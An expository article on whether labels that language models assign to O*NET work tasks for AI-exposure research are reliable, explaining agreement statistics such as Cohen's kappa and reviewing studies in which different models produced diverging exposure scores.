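# The Reliability of Task Labels Assigned by Language Models: Agreement Across Models, Prompt Wordings and Stated Reasons

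## How models label tasks and how agreement is measured

Task annotation means assigning labels from a fixed scheme to descriptions of tasks. Economists who study automation apply it to thousands of short statements about what people do at work. They label each statement by how much of the task a machine could take over, then use the labels to calculate which occupations could change most, whether those occupations pay well, and how rich and poor countries differ. Since 2023, researchers have often used large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to assign the labels, because a model can make millions of judgements, more than any team of annotators could.

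Each entry in the resulting table is a judgement, and another rater might have judged differently. A rater is a person, or a model with a given prompt (the written instruction it receives) and given settings. Researchers can check how much the choice of rater matters by changing the rater and counting the labels that change. They need to account for chance agreement, because even raters who know nothing often agree.

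### The task list and the exposure rubric

Most of the studies discussed here start from O\*NET, a free database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 tasks in release 31.0, each tied to exactly one occupation. For example, one task for survey researchers is to "consult with clients to identify survey needs". A task counts as core if it scores at least 67% on relevance and at least 3.0 on average importance, and as supplemental otherwise. The list changes over time. The August 2026 release updated 218 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

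Researchers label tasks rather than whole jobs because a technology can take over only part of a job. Much later work copies or reacts to the rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI-led study published in *Science* in 2024. The rubric classifies each task by whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. E0 means the model saves little or no time, or makes the output worse. E1 means a chatbot alone could save that much time without losing quality. E2 means a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of the model could. The full rubric also has a separate code for image tools, which the analysis folds into E2. *GPTs are GPTs* calls the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and says it was chosen partly because annotators could interpret it easily.

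An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores, with each core task counting twice as much as a supplemental one. The score has three versions. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds E2 tasks at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight.

Suppose an occupation has three core tasks labelled E1, E2 and E0, and two supplemental tasks labelled E2 and E0. Each core task has a weight of a quarter and each supplemental task an eighth, so alpha is 0.25, beta about 0.44 and zeta 0.625. If a second rater labels the core E2 task E0 instead, beta drops to 0.31 and zeta to 0.375. Measured by zeta, that one label moves the occupation from mostly exposed to mostly unexposed. This matters because the best-known results depend on how many workers fall above or below such thresholds. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks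 exposed, and that 19% are in occupations with more than half exposed.

### GPT-4 as a rater

The authors, along with contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, used this rubric to label O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities" and a subset of its tasks. These activities are more general than tasks, and several occupations can share one. An early version of GPT-4 used the rubric to label every task. The difference in unit matters. For example, gambling cage workers and online merchants share the activity of executing financial transactions, but cage workers do it in person and online merchants do it entirely on a computer.

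Across the three labels, people and GPT-4 agreed 65.6% of the time. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) rounds this to 66% when describing how the rubric became the standard reference. The figure probably overstates the agreement a little, because Eloundou and colleagues had adjusted the GPT-4 prompt to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels.

The researchers warned that GPT-4's labels change with the rubric's wording, the order of its parts, its examples, its level of detail and its definitions of key terms. When GPT-4 used a second version of the rubric, only 76.0% of its labels matched those from the first. The researchers treated neither the human nor the machine labels as ground truth, and they used the human labels for their primary results.

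Later work has repeated the 2023 scores more often than these caveats. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace the scores through later studies, including one of chatbot adoption in Denmark and one of jobs and wages in the United Kingdom. They find that policy-facing work still relies on assessments of what a model could do in early 2023. The model-generated scores in particular remain in use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026) used GPT-4's beta scores as its primary measure and left the human scores out of its comparisons.

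### The Global Automation Atlas

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026), which appeared in October 2026, reports a far larger labelling exercise. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a lightweight Google model, judged each of 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for 124 countries, producing about 2.33 million labelled task-country pairs. Each request consisted of a long fixed prompt, a short task title and a country name. The model ran at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in its output, so identical requests can return different labels.

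The Atlas asks a broader question than the earlier rubric. It covers any technology already on the market, robots and ordinary office software included, and it asks whether typical employers in the named country would cut human labour on the core of the task. The answer is an exposure level from 0 to 3:

- Level 0: no credible way for current technology to take labour off the core of the task.
- Level 1: technology may help, but it does not materially reduce the human labour that the core of the task needs.
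- Level 2: technology could take over a nontrivial share, while people remain central.
- Level 3: technology could take over a large share, or most of the task.

Tasks at level 2 or 3 count as exposed. The main figure for each country is the share of tasks that are exposed, which ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Across all countries, 34.5% of the labels are 0, 24.1% are 1, 33.8% are 2 and 7.5% are 3. These proportions determine how often two raters would agree by chance.

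Each record also includes a technology channel, the mechanism that would perform the task: physical execution (a warehouse robot), rule-based workflow (payroll rules), information transformation (translation), planning and control (delivery routing), inference and scoring (spotting defects), or none. The labour margin field records whether the technology would mainly replace workers, mainly assist them, or plausibly do either, with an "unclear" option for the rest. A yes-or-no field records whether AI is material, meaning that the automation would not work in essentially the same way without a learned model. Payroll software, for example, can automate most of a task without AI.

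The model also writes a one-sentence rationale of at most 35 words. For the task of trading securities, it cites algorithmic trading that has already displaced manual order entry in Australia and the lack of electronic trading systems in Burundi.

### Reliability and validity

Garg and colleagues tested the stability of their labels in three ways. In relabelling, a second model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, labelled the same tasks with the same prompt and scheme. In the paraphrase test, the original model relabelled 1,000 tasks under three reworded prompts intended to have the same meaning. In rationale recovery, gpt-5.4-mini predicted a task's hidden label from the task and its rationale. The first two tests used prompts that named no country, so they cover the basic task judgement, not the country adjustments that the Atlas is mainly about.

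Relabelling and paraphrasing measure reliability, which is how far a measurement stays the same when something that should not matter changes. Rationale recovery is related, but it checks whether the label and the reason fit together. A model could give a coherent reason for a label that it would not assign a second time.

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and high reliability does not guarantee it. If every model has learned the same exaggerated idea of what software can do for lawyers, for example, they will all overrate how exposed legal tasks are and still agree closely. Garg and colleagues note that agreement across models and prompts can reflect this kind of shared error. Low reliability does limit validity, because if two models disagree about whether a task is exposed, at least one of them is wrong.

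Testing the validity of labels requires comparing them with external evidence. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that an exposure score is a claim about the world, which researchers should tie to such evidence and recheck as the technology changes. But nobody has a definitive list of which tasks are exposed. Observed use of AI is an imperfect substitute, since workers may not yet be using a tool that could already do the task.

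Even in fields that have reference labels, those labels can be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had seven models sort descriptions of laboratory tests into categories. On the main set, every pair of models had a Cohen's kappa above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. But two databases that had both labelled the same 236 tests contradicted each other on 24 of them. When the models disagreed with a reference label, someone had to read the test description to find out which was wrong.

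### Measures of agreement

The simplest statistics are percentages. Exact agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same label. A 0 and a 1 count as a disagreement just as much as a 0 and a 3. Binary agreement is the share of items that both raters place on the same side of the threshold for counting a task as exposed. It ignores differences between labels on the same side, so a 2 and a 3 agree but a 1 and a 2 do not. Within-one-level agreement is the share of items on which the labels differ by at most one level. It therefore counts a 1 and a 2 as agreement, even though this is the only one-level difference that changes whether a task counts as exposed.

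A single summary figure can hide disagreement between raters, as an invented example shows. Suppose rater A assigns 50 of 200 tasks to each of the four levels, 0 to 3. Rater B copies A's labels but swaps half of the 0s with half of the 1s, and half of the 2s with half of the 3s. Rater C copies A's labels but turns every 1 into a 2 and every 2 into a 1. Both B and C agree with A exactly on 50% of tasks and within one level on 100%. On the binary split between levels 0–1 and 2–3, B agrees with A on every task, but C agrees on only half, the rate expected by chance. All three raters label 50% of tasks as exposed, so comparing only that share would reveal no disagreement.

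None of these percentages allows for luck. Cohen's kappa does, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the standard formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Pe is the sum, over all categories, of the share of items one rater puts in the category times the share the other rater puts in it. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that the raters could have achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

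Unweighted kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, whereas weighted kappa penalizes larger ones more. The penalty grows in proportion to the gap between labels (linear weights) or to its square (quadratic weights), and the average penalty is compared with what chance would produce. With quadratic weights, a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses quadratic weights to compare models with experts and crowd workers.

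The choice of weights can change how strong the agreement appears a good deal, even when the labels are the same. Raters B and C each miss A by one level on half the tasks. Their plain kappa with A is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.33. With linear weights it is 0.60, and with quadratic weights 0.80. B and C get identical scores on all three versions because the weights depend on the size of a miss, not on where it falls on the scale. Measuring agreement at the exposed threshold requires a separate kappa for the binary split, where B scores 1 and C scores 0.

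Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two fixed raters. With three models, it can be calculated for each pair, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) says that a single kappa for the whole panel is an invalid estimate that comes with no warning. The usual alternative is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and can use a different distance for categories, ordered levels or numbers. Because alpha summarizes the whole panel in one number, two models that agree closely and a third that differs greatly from them can produce the same alpha as three models that all disagree moderately.

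When the scores are numbers, such as the exposure of an occupation, researchers usually measure agreement with correlations. A rank correlation such as Spearman's measures how similarly two raters order the items and ignores the level of their scores. If one rater scores every occupation 0.2 higher than another, their rank correlation is perfect, but the first rater may still place far more occupations above a given threshold. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a straight line, is also unaffected by a constant shift.

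The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends it for continuous scores because it can measure absolute agreement as well as correlation. The absolute-agreement version is lower when one rater is stricter than another. The consistency version, which Henseke and colleagues use, ignores constant differences in level between raters, so it is more like a rank correlation. Both versions also depend on how much the items differ, so the same two raters will look more reliable on a list that runs from bricklaying to translation than on a list of office tasks.

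### What chance alone produces

Suppose two raters ignore the task and each pick one of the four levels at random, with equal probability. There are 16 equally likely pairs of labels. The labels match in 4 pairs, so exact agreement is 25%. They fall on the same side of the exposed threshold in 8 pairs, so binary agreement is 50%. They are one level apart in 6 pairs, which together with the 4 matches puts 10 of the 16 pairs, or 62.5%, within one level.

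A rater who answers 1 to everything does better still, because 1 is within one level of 0, 1 and 2. This rater would score 75% if the labels were evenly spread. The Atlas uses level 3 for only 7.5% of its country-by-country labels, so always answering 1 scores about 92% against them.

| | Exact | Binary | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters guess, all levels equally likely | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
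| Two raters guess in the Atlas's proportions | 30% | 51% | 68% |
| One rater always answers 1, the other's labels are evenly spread | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One rater always answers 1, the other's labels follow the Atlas's proportions | 24% | 59% | 92% |

So a within-one-level figure in the nineties can mean very little on a four-level scale. It rules out wild disagreement, the 0s against 3s, and not much more. (The last row is a warning and not a direct benchmark for the Atlas's relabelling test, since that test used labels made without a country, and their mix of levels may differ.)

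Percentage agreement on binary labels has a similar problem, because the same figure can mean middling or rather poor agreement depending on how the labels are split. In the relabelling test, the two models agreed on exposed status for 75.1% of tasks. If both labelled half the tasks exposed, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.751 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.50. If both put 80% of the tasks in the same class, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and kappa falls to (0.751 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.22.

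The Eloundou labels contain a real example of this. People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, compared with 65.6% across all three labels. But E1 is rare. People gave it to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%, and two raters assigning it at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. That leaves a kappa of roughly 0.23, close to the Pearson correlation of 0.22 that Eloundou and colleagues report for the same comparison. Working backwards from the percentages, only about 5% of tasks got an E1 from both, so GPT-4 gave E1 to around a third of the tasks that people had marked E1, even though both used the label at nearly the same rate. The same arithmetic gives a kappa of about 0.44 for the three-way labels, so agreement beyond chance is higher there despite the lower percentage.

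In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models annotated the same set of answers. Agreement on one category was high because all three models marked nearly every answer "false". They did not agree on which few answers to mark "true". Kappa averaged 0.118 over the whole exercise.

Chance agreement can't be observed, so kappa relies on an estimate of it. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that Cohen's method of estimating it has been criticized and that Gwet's alternative has become more popular. The usual criticism is that kappa can be low when most items belong in one category, even if raters rarely disagree. For example, two careful raters who both find that 95% of tasks are unexposed can get a poor kappa after a few disagreements. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater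 agreement in radiological studies* adds that this sensitivity makes kappas from different studies hard to compare. This is a fair objection to reporting kappa alone, but less of a reason to return to raw percentages, which depend on the label shares just as much without making that dependence visible.

A cruder correction is to assume that all categories are equally likely. Garg and colleagues do this for the technology channel, where six options give a chance benchmark of 17%. But the model answered "none" for 39.3% of their country-by-country labels. Two raters guessing at random in the same proportions as those labels would agree about 24% of the time, so the 17% benchmark makes agreement look somewhat better than it is.

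## The view that labels are stable enough for broad patterns

Researchers who relabel their tasks with a second model tend to find a lot of disagreement about individual tasks. Some use the labels anyway, and they can reasonably argue that readers want to know which occupations are more exposed than others, or how exposure changes with income. Those comparisons average over many labels, and hardly anyone needs to know whether one particular task out of 18,797 deserves a 1 or a 2. If another model would produce much the same comparisons, its different labels for single tasks do little harm.

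Garg and colleagues compared models and prompts and concluded that broad patterns are more stable than exact levels and the threshold for counting a task as exposed. This is a significant concession, because their main figure for each country is the share of tasks above that threshold. Their conclusion supports comparisons ("accountants are more exposed than surgeons") better than quantities ("41% of tasks are exposed").

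### The Atlas relabelling test

Garg and colleagues began with a version of their labels whose prompt named no country and instead asked Gemini-3.1-flash-lite to assume a generic, ordinary workplace. The model returned usable labels for 18,177 of the 18,797 tasks submitted. After gpt-5.4-mini relabelled those tasks, 18,169 had a valid exposure level from both models.

The table compares each result with the agreement expected by chance, first if raters use all options equally often and then if they use them in the proportions of the Atlas's country-by-country labels. The last column shows the kappa that each estimate implies. These figures are rough because the true kappas depend on how often each model used each label in this test.

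| | Observed agreement | Chance, options equally likely | Chance, Atlas proportions | Implied kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact level | 48.1% | 25% | 30% | 0.26–0.31 |
| Exposed or not | 75.1% | 50% | 51% | 0.49–0.50 |
| Within one level | 95.0% | 62.5% | 68% | 0.85–0.87 |
| Technology channel | 61.8% | 17% | 24% | 0.50–0.54 |
| Whether AI is material | 72.3% | 50% | 60% | 0.31–0.45 |
| Labour margin, exposed tasks | 48.5% | 33% | 43% | 0.09–0.23 |

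The two models put about 4,500 tasks on opposite sides of the exposed threshold, but their labels differed by two or three levels on only about 900. The broad-patterns view depends on such large disagreements being rare. However, the 95% agreement within one level somewhat overstates how closely the models agreed, because gpt-5.4-mini favoured the middle of the scale, where a label is within one level of most others.

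The models' 61.8% agreement on the technology channel is about as far above chance as their 75.1% agreement on exposed status, because chance agreement is lower with six options. Agreement on the labour margin was weaker. If the models used its options in the Atlas's proportions, they agreed only about five percentage points more often than chance. The prompt may explain part of this low agreement, because it requires the answer "unclear" for any task at level 1. If the comparison includes tasks that only one model counted as exposed, the margins for those tasks could not match. Even so, this test gives little support to findings that rely on the margin, such as the Atlas's result that women work disproportionately in occupations where technology would replace labour.

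The prompts named no country, so the test cannot show whether gpt-5.4-mini would make the same country adjustments. The paper's main results depend on these adjustments, which are large. In low-income economies, 43.2% of task-country pairs count as exposed when the model rates the task for the United States but not when it rates the same task for the local country. Two models could therefore agree closely about tasks in general but disagree about which tasks are exposed in a particular country, such as Burundi.

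Garg and colleagues instead check their country adjustments against outside evidence. In one test, they predicted how sophisticated firms' technology was in countries they had left out when fitting the model. Country-specific scores predicted this better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 comparisons. But after they removed the average differences between countries, industries and business functions, the remaining variation in the scores explained almost nothing. This fits the view that the scores are usable only for broad patterns.

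### Rankings across three developers

A different index provides stronger evidence that rankings are stable. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) asked how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well. They gave 17,951 occupation–task pairs to three models from separate developers, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3.

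Each model first judged whether a task needed a physical body, and the task scored zero if it did. The model rated the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as how easily someone could verify the result and how cheaply a developer could simulate the setting. The researchers averaged each task's eight ratings, rescaled the average to 0–100, and then averaged the task scores within each occupation, giving important tasks more weight.

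| | Agreement on the gate | Task correlation | Occupation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.3% | 0.898 | 0.971 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 | 94.1% | 0.870 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 | 93.6% | 0.868 | 0.970 |

All three models rank computer and mathematical occupations highest, office and administrative support next, and construction lowest. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call their index "highly robust" to the choice of model.

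The rise from about 0.88 for tasks to 0.97 for occupations is the main statistical argument for this whole view. Suppose a model's score for a task has three parts:

score = shared judgement + the model's general leniency + an error specific to that task

Averaging over *n* tasks divides the variance of the task-specific errors by *n*, provided the errors are independent. An occupation here has about 20 tasks, so the typical error would shrink by a factor of about 4.5. In practice it will shrink by less, since a model that misjudges one of a lawyer's tasks will probably misjudge others in the same way. Averaging does not reduce a model's leniency. GLM-5.3 scored the average task 4.4 points higher than Gemini did, and the average occupation 4.1 points higher (33.1 against 29.0). GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation average was 29.3. Among tasks that passed the gate, the averages were 52.0 for Gemini,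 52.1 for GPT and 59.6 for GLM.

These correlations depend heavily on the gate. About 43% or 44% of tasks score zero under each model, while the rest average more than 50. The published means and standard deviations imply that this split alone accounts for about 80% of the variance in Gemini's task scores. If Gemini and GPT had agreed on the gate as often as they did but given unrelated scores to the tasks that passed, their scores would still have correlated at about 0.74. The actual correlation of 0.898 is well above that, so the scores evidently also agree among the tasks that passed. But a good part of the "broad structure" is the difference between desk work and manual work, which few people would have doubted.

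Under all three models, the occupation index correlates at 0.91 or 0.92 with GPT-4's beta scores from 2023. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only tasks that passed the gate, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. The two indices measure different things, so the drop does not mean the labels are unreliable. But it is further evidence that a correlation can look high when the list includes occupations as different as dishwashers and payroll clerks.

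A list with fewer manual tasks is a harder test of agreement. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) took 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job adverts and had eight models, each from a different developer, estimate how much of each task current AI could perform. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, with a mean of 0.76. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.687, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.673. They conclude that the models agree more on how tasks rank than on the absolute estimates, though the gap between those figures is not large.

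Averaging helped less here. At the level of whole roles, the correlation between two current models from different developers was 0.68. Differences among tasks within the same role made up 65.3% of the variance in exposure, so the role averages are close together and small disagreements can reorder them. The correlation was lower between a model and its own earlier version, at 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova.

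Ledingham and colleagues respond by averaging the eight models' scores. Fifteen expert reviewers scored 71 of the tasks and agreed with one another poorly, with an alpha of 0.361. The models' average score correlated at 0.894 with the reviewers' average, which was higher than the correlation for any single model. On this evidence, a small panel of people would not have produced steadier labels, although models can agree because they share an error.

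### When a difference in strictness matters

If one model scores every task higher than another by the same amount, some statistical results will not change. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) makes this argument about two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet. Both models scored 3,666 tasks, and their scores correlated at 0.762, but Sonnet's averaged 8.6 points higher. Researchers often standardize scores before using them in a regression, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Adding 8.6 points to every score also raises the mean by 8.6, so standardizing removes the extra points and the regression coefficient stays the same.

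Standardizing also removes the difference when one model's scores are stretched relative to another's. GLM-5.3's scores look stretched relative to Gemini's, because its average for tasks that passed the gate was about 15% higher and its occupation scores were about 16% more spread out.

However, it cannot remove disagreement about particular tasks, which was substantial between Haiku and Sonnet. For 95% of tasks, the difference between their scores fell within about 35 points either side of the average gap. The 8.6 points are minor compared with that spread.

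The argument also doesn't help anyone who reports a share of tasks above a threshold, since a model that gives higher ratings puts more tasks over it. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 O\*NET tasks on a four-level scale of how much an AI agent could take over. Their headline result is that agents could at least partly take over 35.2% of task time in world employment. A blind human rating of 300 tasks agreed with the models' consensus at a kappa of 0.85. The models agreed with each other at a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.77, but quadratic weights penalize a one-level miss only lightly, even when it moves a task across the threshold used to calculate the 35.2%.

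### The kind of question asked

Models can agree far more closely than this on more factual questions, as the kappas above 0.9 in the bioassay study show. Van Weesep and colleagues gave each model the title, description, comments and protocol of a laboratory test, along with written definitions of the categories. The model had to say, for instance, whether the test used cells, whole organisms or purified molecules. About 71% of the 1,097 tests in the main set were cell-based, so chance agreement was around 57%. With that much chance agreement, a kappa of 0.9 means two models gave the same label roughly 96% of the time.

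Written definitions seem to be part of the reason. When van Weesep and colleagues removed them from the prompt for a subset of 500 tests, 3.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels and 10.8% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's changed. Even with definitions, the models disagreed on some tests. One test used the malaria parasite, a single-celled organism. The official definition limits "cell-based" to cells taken from multicellular organisms, so the right answer was "organism-based". Three models chose it and four chose "cell-based". On a smaller set of 226 tests, where the models often disagreed about the organism-based and cell-free categories, most kappas were above 0.8 but not 0.9.

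The question may not explain the whole difference from the Atlas. The models were also different, and the bioassay models read a full description and ran at a temperature of zero, while the Atlas model read a title of five to ten words and ran at 1.0.

*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because only the question changes. The same fourteen models scored the same 100 groups of content from Chinese job adverts on several dimensions. The intraclass correlation for a single model was 0.92 for hands-on manual skill, 0.81 for exposure to language models, and 0.57 for human complementarity. Some of that spread may reflect how much the items differ on each dimension, but the order makes sense, since a rater can usually tell from a description whether work is manual but has to guess much more about how well a person and a machine would complement each other.

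The larger studies show the same contrast. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, agreement on the gate question, whether a task needs a body, works out to a kappa of about 0.87 to 0.90. In the Atlas, the models agreed fairly well on which kind of technology would do a task and poorly on whether it would replace workers or assist them. The Atlas's exposure level is more like the second question, because it depends on a guess about what typical employers would do.

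## The view that scores depend too much on which model is asked

The studies in which models ranked occupations similarly mostly used their own questions, but much of the literature still relies on the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs*. Three economists gave that rubric to newer models and got very different answers about the same tasks. They argue that nobody should draw conclusions about jobs from one model's labels. Even if the models agreed, they would still doubt that a language model is the right tool for this measurement.

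### The replication

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) varied only the model doing the rating in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate identical task descriptions using the established rubric and the same data pipeline, then compared the results with the original GPT-4 scores. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold, and agreement on task labels was as low as 57%. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who tested their own index on three models because of these results, report that the highest agreement was 73%.

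Differences between models remained after averaging over an occupation's tasks. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Yin says the models' rankings of occupations "barely correlate", but Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, whose rubric first separates physical tasks from the rest, found correlations of about 0.97.

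Public accounts of the study use the range 14% to 51% for two different quantities. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, gives it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", and the Financial Times also describes it as a share of jobs. The first description is correct. The working paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure, which matches 0.51 divided by 0.14, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite the same two numbers as means. The share of occupations that a model rates as high risk runs from 3% to 51%, according to Northwestern. Both ranges end at 51%, which may have caused the confusion.

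### How much of the gap is strictness

According to the Financial Times, Gemini had the lowest mean score and Claude the highest. Every task scores between 0 and 1, so if the two means are plain averages over tasks, a gap of 0.37 requires the models to disagree on at least 37% of tasks. No pair of models agreed on less than 57% of tasks, so these two disagreed on at most 43%. Claude therefore chose the label that meant more exposure in more than four out of five of their disagreements.

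Claude moved some tasks from unexposed to exposed and left others unchanged. If the moved tasks are concentrated in certain occupations, the ranking of occupations changes as well as the level of the scores. This is more damaging than a uniform difference in level, which researchers can remove by standardizing the scores.

The phrase "direct exposure" suggests that the means count only E1 labels, the tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up enough. If so, Gemini and Claude would agree by chance on whether a task is E1 about 49% of the time (0.14 × 0.51 + 0.86 × 0.49). Their actual agreement would be between 57% and 63%, for a kappa of 0.15 to 0.27. People and GPT-4 had a similarly low kappa of 0.23 on the same label in 2023.

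The range from 3% to 51% in the share of occupations rated high risk may add little information to the range in means, though it sounds worse. Suppose occupation scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and "high risk" means a score above 0.5. A model with a mean of 0.14 would then rate about 4% of occupations high risk, and a model with a mean of 0.51 would rate about 52% high risk. These settings are invented, but changing only the mean comes close to reproducing the published figures. Still, anyone planning a retraining programme would probably want to know how many occupations are at high risk, and that number depends almost entirely on the choice of model.

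### What happened to the employment estimates

Economists mostly use exposure scores in other research, such as studies of whether AI has caused job losses. Yin and colleagues therefore computed a difference-in-differences estimate from each model's scores. This method compares the change in an outcome after an event between a more affected group and a less affected one. The exposure scores determine who counts as more affected.

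In data on individuals, the size of the coefficient varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. In data on counties, the estimate went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive. The Financial Times reports a weak negative effect on employment with the original GPT-4 scores and a weak positive one with Gemini's. Yin describes this in an opinion piece as employment losses under one model and gains under another, which slightly overstates the difference, because an insignificant positive estimate is compatible with no effect. The choice of model determined whether the researchers found job losses or no significant effect.

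The estimate changed with the rater even though county figures average over a great many labels, and this alone is a problem for the broad-patterns view.

Yin and colleagues call the problem non-classical measurement error. In the classical case, a score equals true exposure plus random noise, and the noise only pulls the estimated effect towards zero. In the non-classical case the error is related to true exposure. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, set out the algebra for a similar problem with usage data:

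estimated effect = true effect × λr / (λ²r + 1)

Here λ is the amount by which the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and r is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the remaining error. The classical case is λ = 1, and if r is 4, the estimate is then 80% of the true effect. With the same r, the estimate happens to be 100% of the true effect for a rater that compresses the scale (λ = 0.5), and 47% for one that stretches it (λ = 2). Coefficients can therefore differ twofold between raters that use the scale differently, even if their scores are equally noisy and rise with true exposure. This could explain some of the 2.4-fold spread, unless standardizing had already removed these differences in scale use.

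This formula cannot explain the change of sign, because the estimate has the same sign as the true effect as long as λ is positive. For the sign to reverse, a model's scores would have to fall as true exposure rises, or its errors would have to be correlated with something else that affects employment. For instance, a model that overrates occupations that were growing for other reasons could turn a negative estimate positive. When both estimates are weak, as they were here, a modest reordering of occupations may be enough. Because the sign change requires some reordering, the county result is better evidence against single-model studies than the spread in means is.

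### The circularity argument

Yin and colleagues also call the whole approach circular, because it uses the technology under study to measure what that technology can do. "Circular" is slightly too strong, since the method doesn't assume the answer in advance. A model can be right or wrong about what models can do, just as a person can be right or wrong about what people can do. The more practical problem is that any change in the technology also changes the instrument used to measure it.

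This is why the authors say that running an old rubric on a new model does not update the scores. The change between two rounds has two parts:

change in score = change in what AI can do + change in how the rater judges

When a rerun uses a new model, scores may change because AI has progressed or because the new model rates tasks differently, and the scores alone cannot separate the two causes. On average, GPT-5 rated tasks and jobs as roughly twice as exposed as GPT-4 had. Part of that increase may reflect real progress, and the Financial Times reports that Yin attributes some of it to newer models' knowledge of recent AI systems. But Gemini 2.5 is also much newer than GPT-4, and its mean was about the same as GPT-4's share of E1 labels. Gemini and Claude are both from 2025, so three years of progress can hardly explain the gap between them.

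Lund and colleagues read the spread as a sign that the rubric particularly suits GPT-4. This is plausible, since the OpenAI researchers had adjusted their prompt to bring GPT-4's answers closer to human labels, and the replication deliberately left the rubric unchanged. Adjusting the prompt separately for each new model would probably narrow the spread. It would also pull the new models' answers towards the human labels, and if those date from 2023, the scores would no longer measure what AI can do now.

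A researcher could try to separate the two parts by having the new model rate both the 2023 technology and the current one. However, information about later systems in the model's training data may still affect its ratings of the 2023 technology.

Some of these criticisms depend on the models disagreeing. If all four had returned identical labels, there would be no 3.6-fold spread, county estimates would not change with the model used, and there would be no reason to pay for a second model. At least one of the models must be badly wrong about the level of exposure, and researchers who use only one cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

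Even if the models agreed perfectly, the other criticisms would still apply. The models could share an error, and a rerun still wouldn't separate changes in the technology from changes in the rater. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* adds that nobody can yet compare the predictions with evidence, so nobody can know whether they are correct. In an opinion piece, Yin also asks whether exposure means that AI can partly automate some tasks, that productivity will rise, or that jobs will disappear. The rubric defines exposure by a 50% time saving, but readers who take a high score to mean job losses would still be mistaken if every model agreed.

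If language models all tended to overrate language models, Gemini's low scores would be surprising, so the disagreement counts against the simplest version of the circularity argument. A subtler version is harder to rule out. Index.vn's *Why ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude differ on which jobs are most exposed*, a second-hand account of a Wall Street Journal story, describes how it might work. Financial analysts took up AI early and used it heavily, their use supplied training data for later models, and those models may rate the occupation differently as a result. Scores would then partly reflect who adopted AI first. This is plausible, but relabelling cannot test it, because all the models could have been trained on data from the same early adopters.

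### Labels grounded in retrieved evidence

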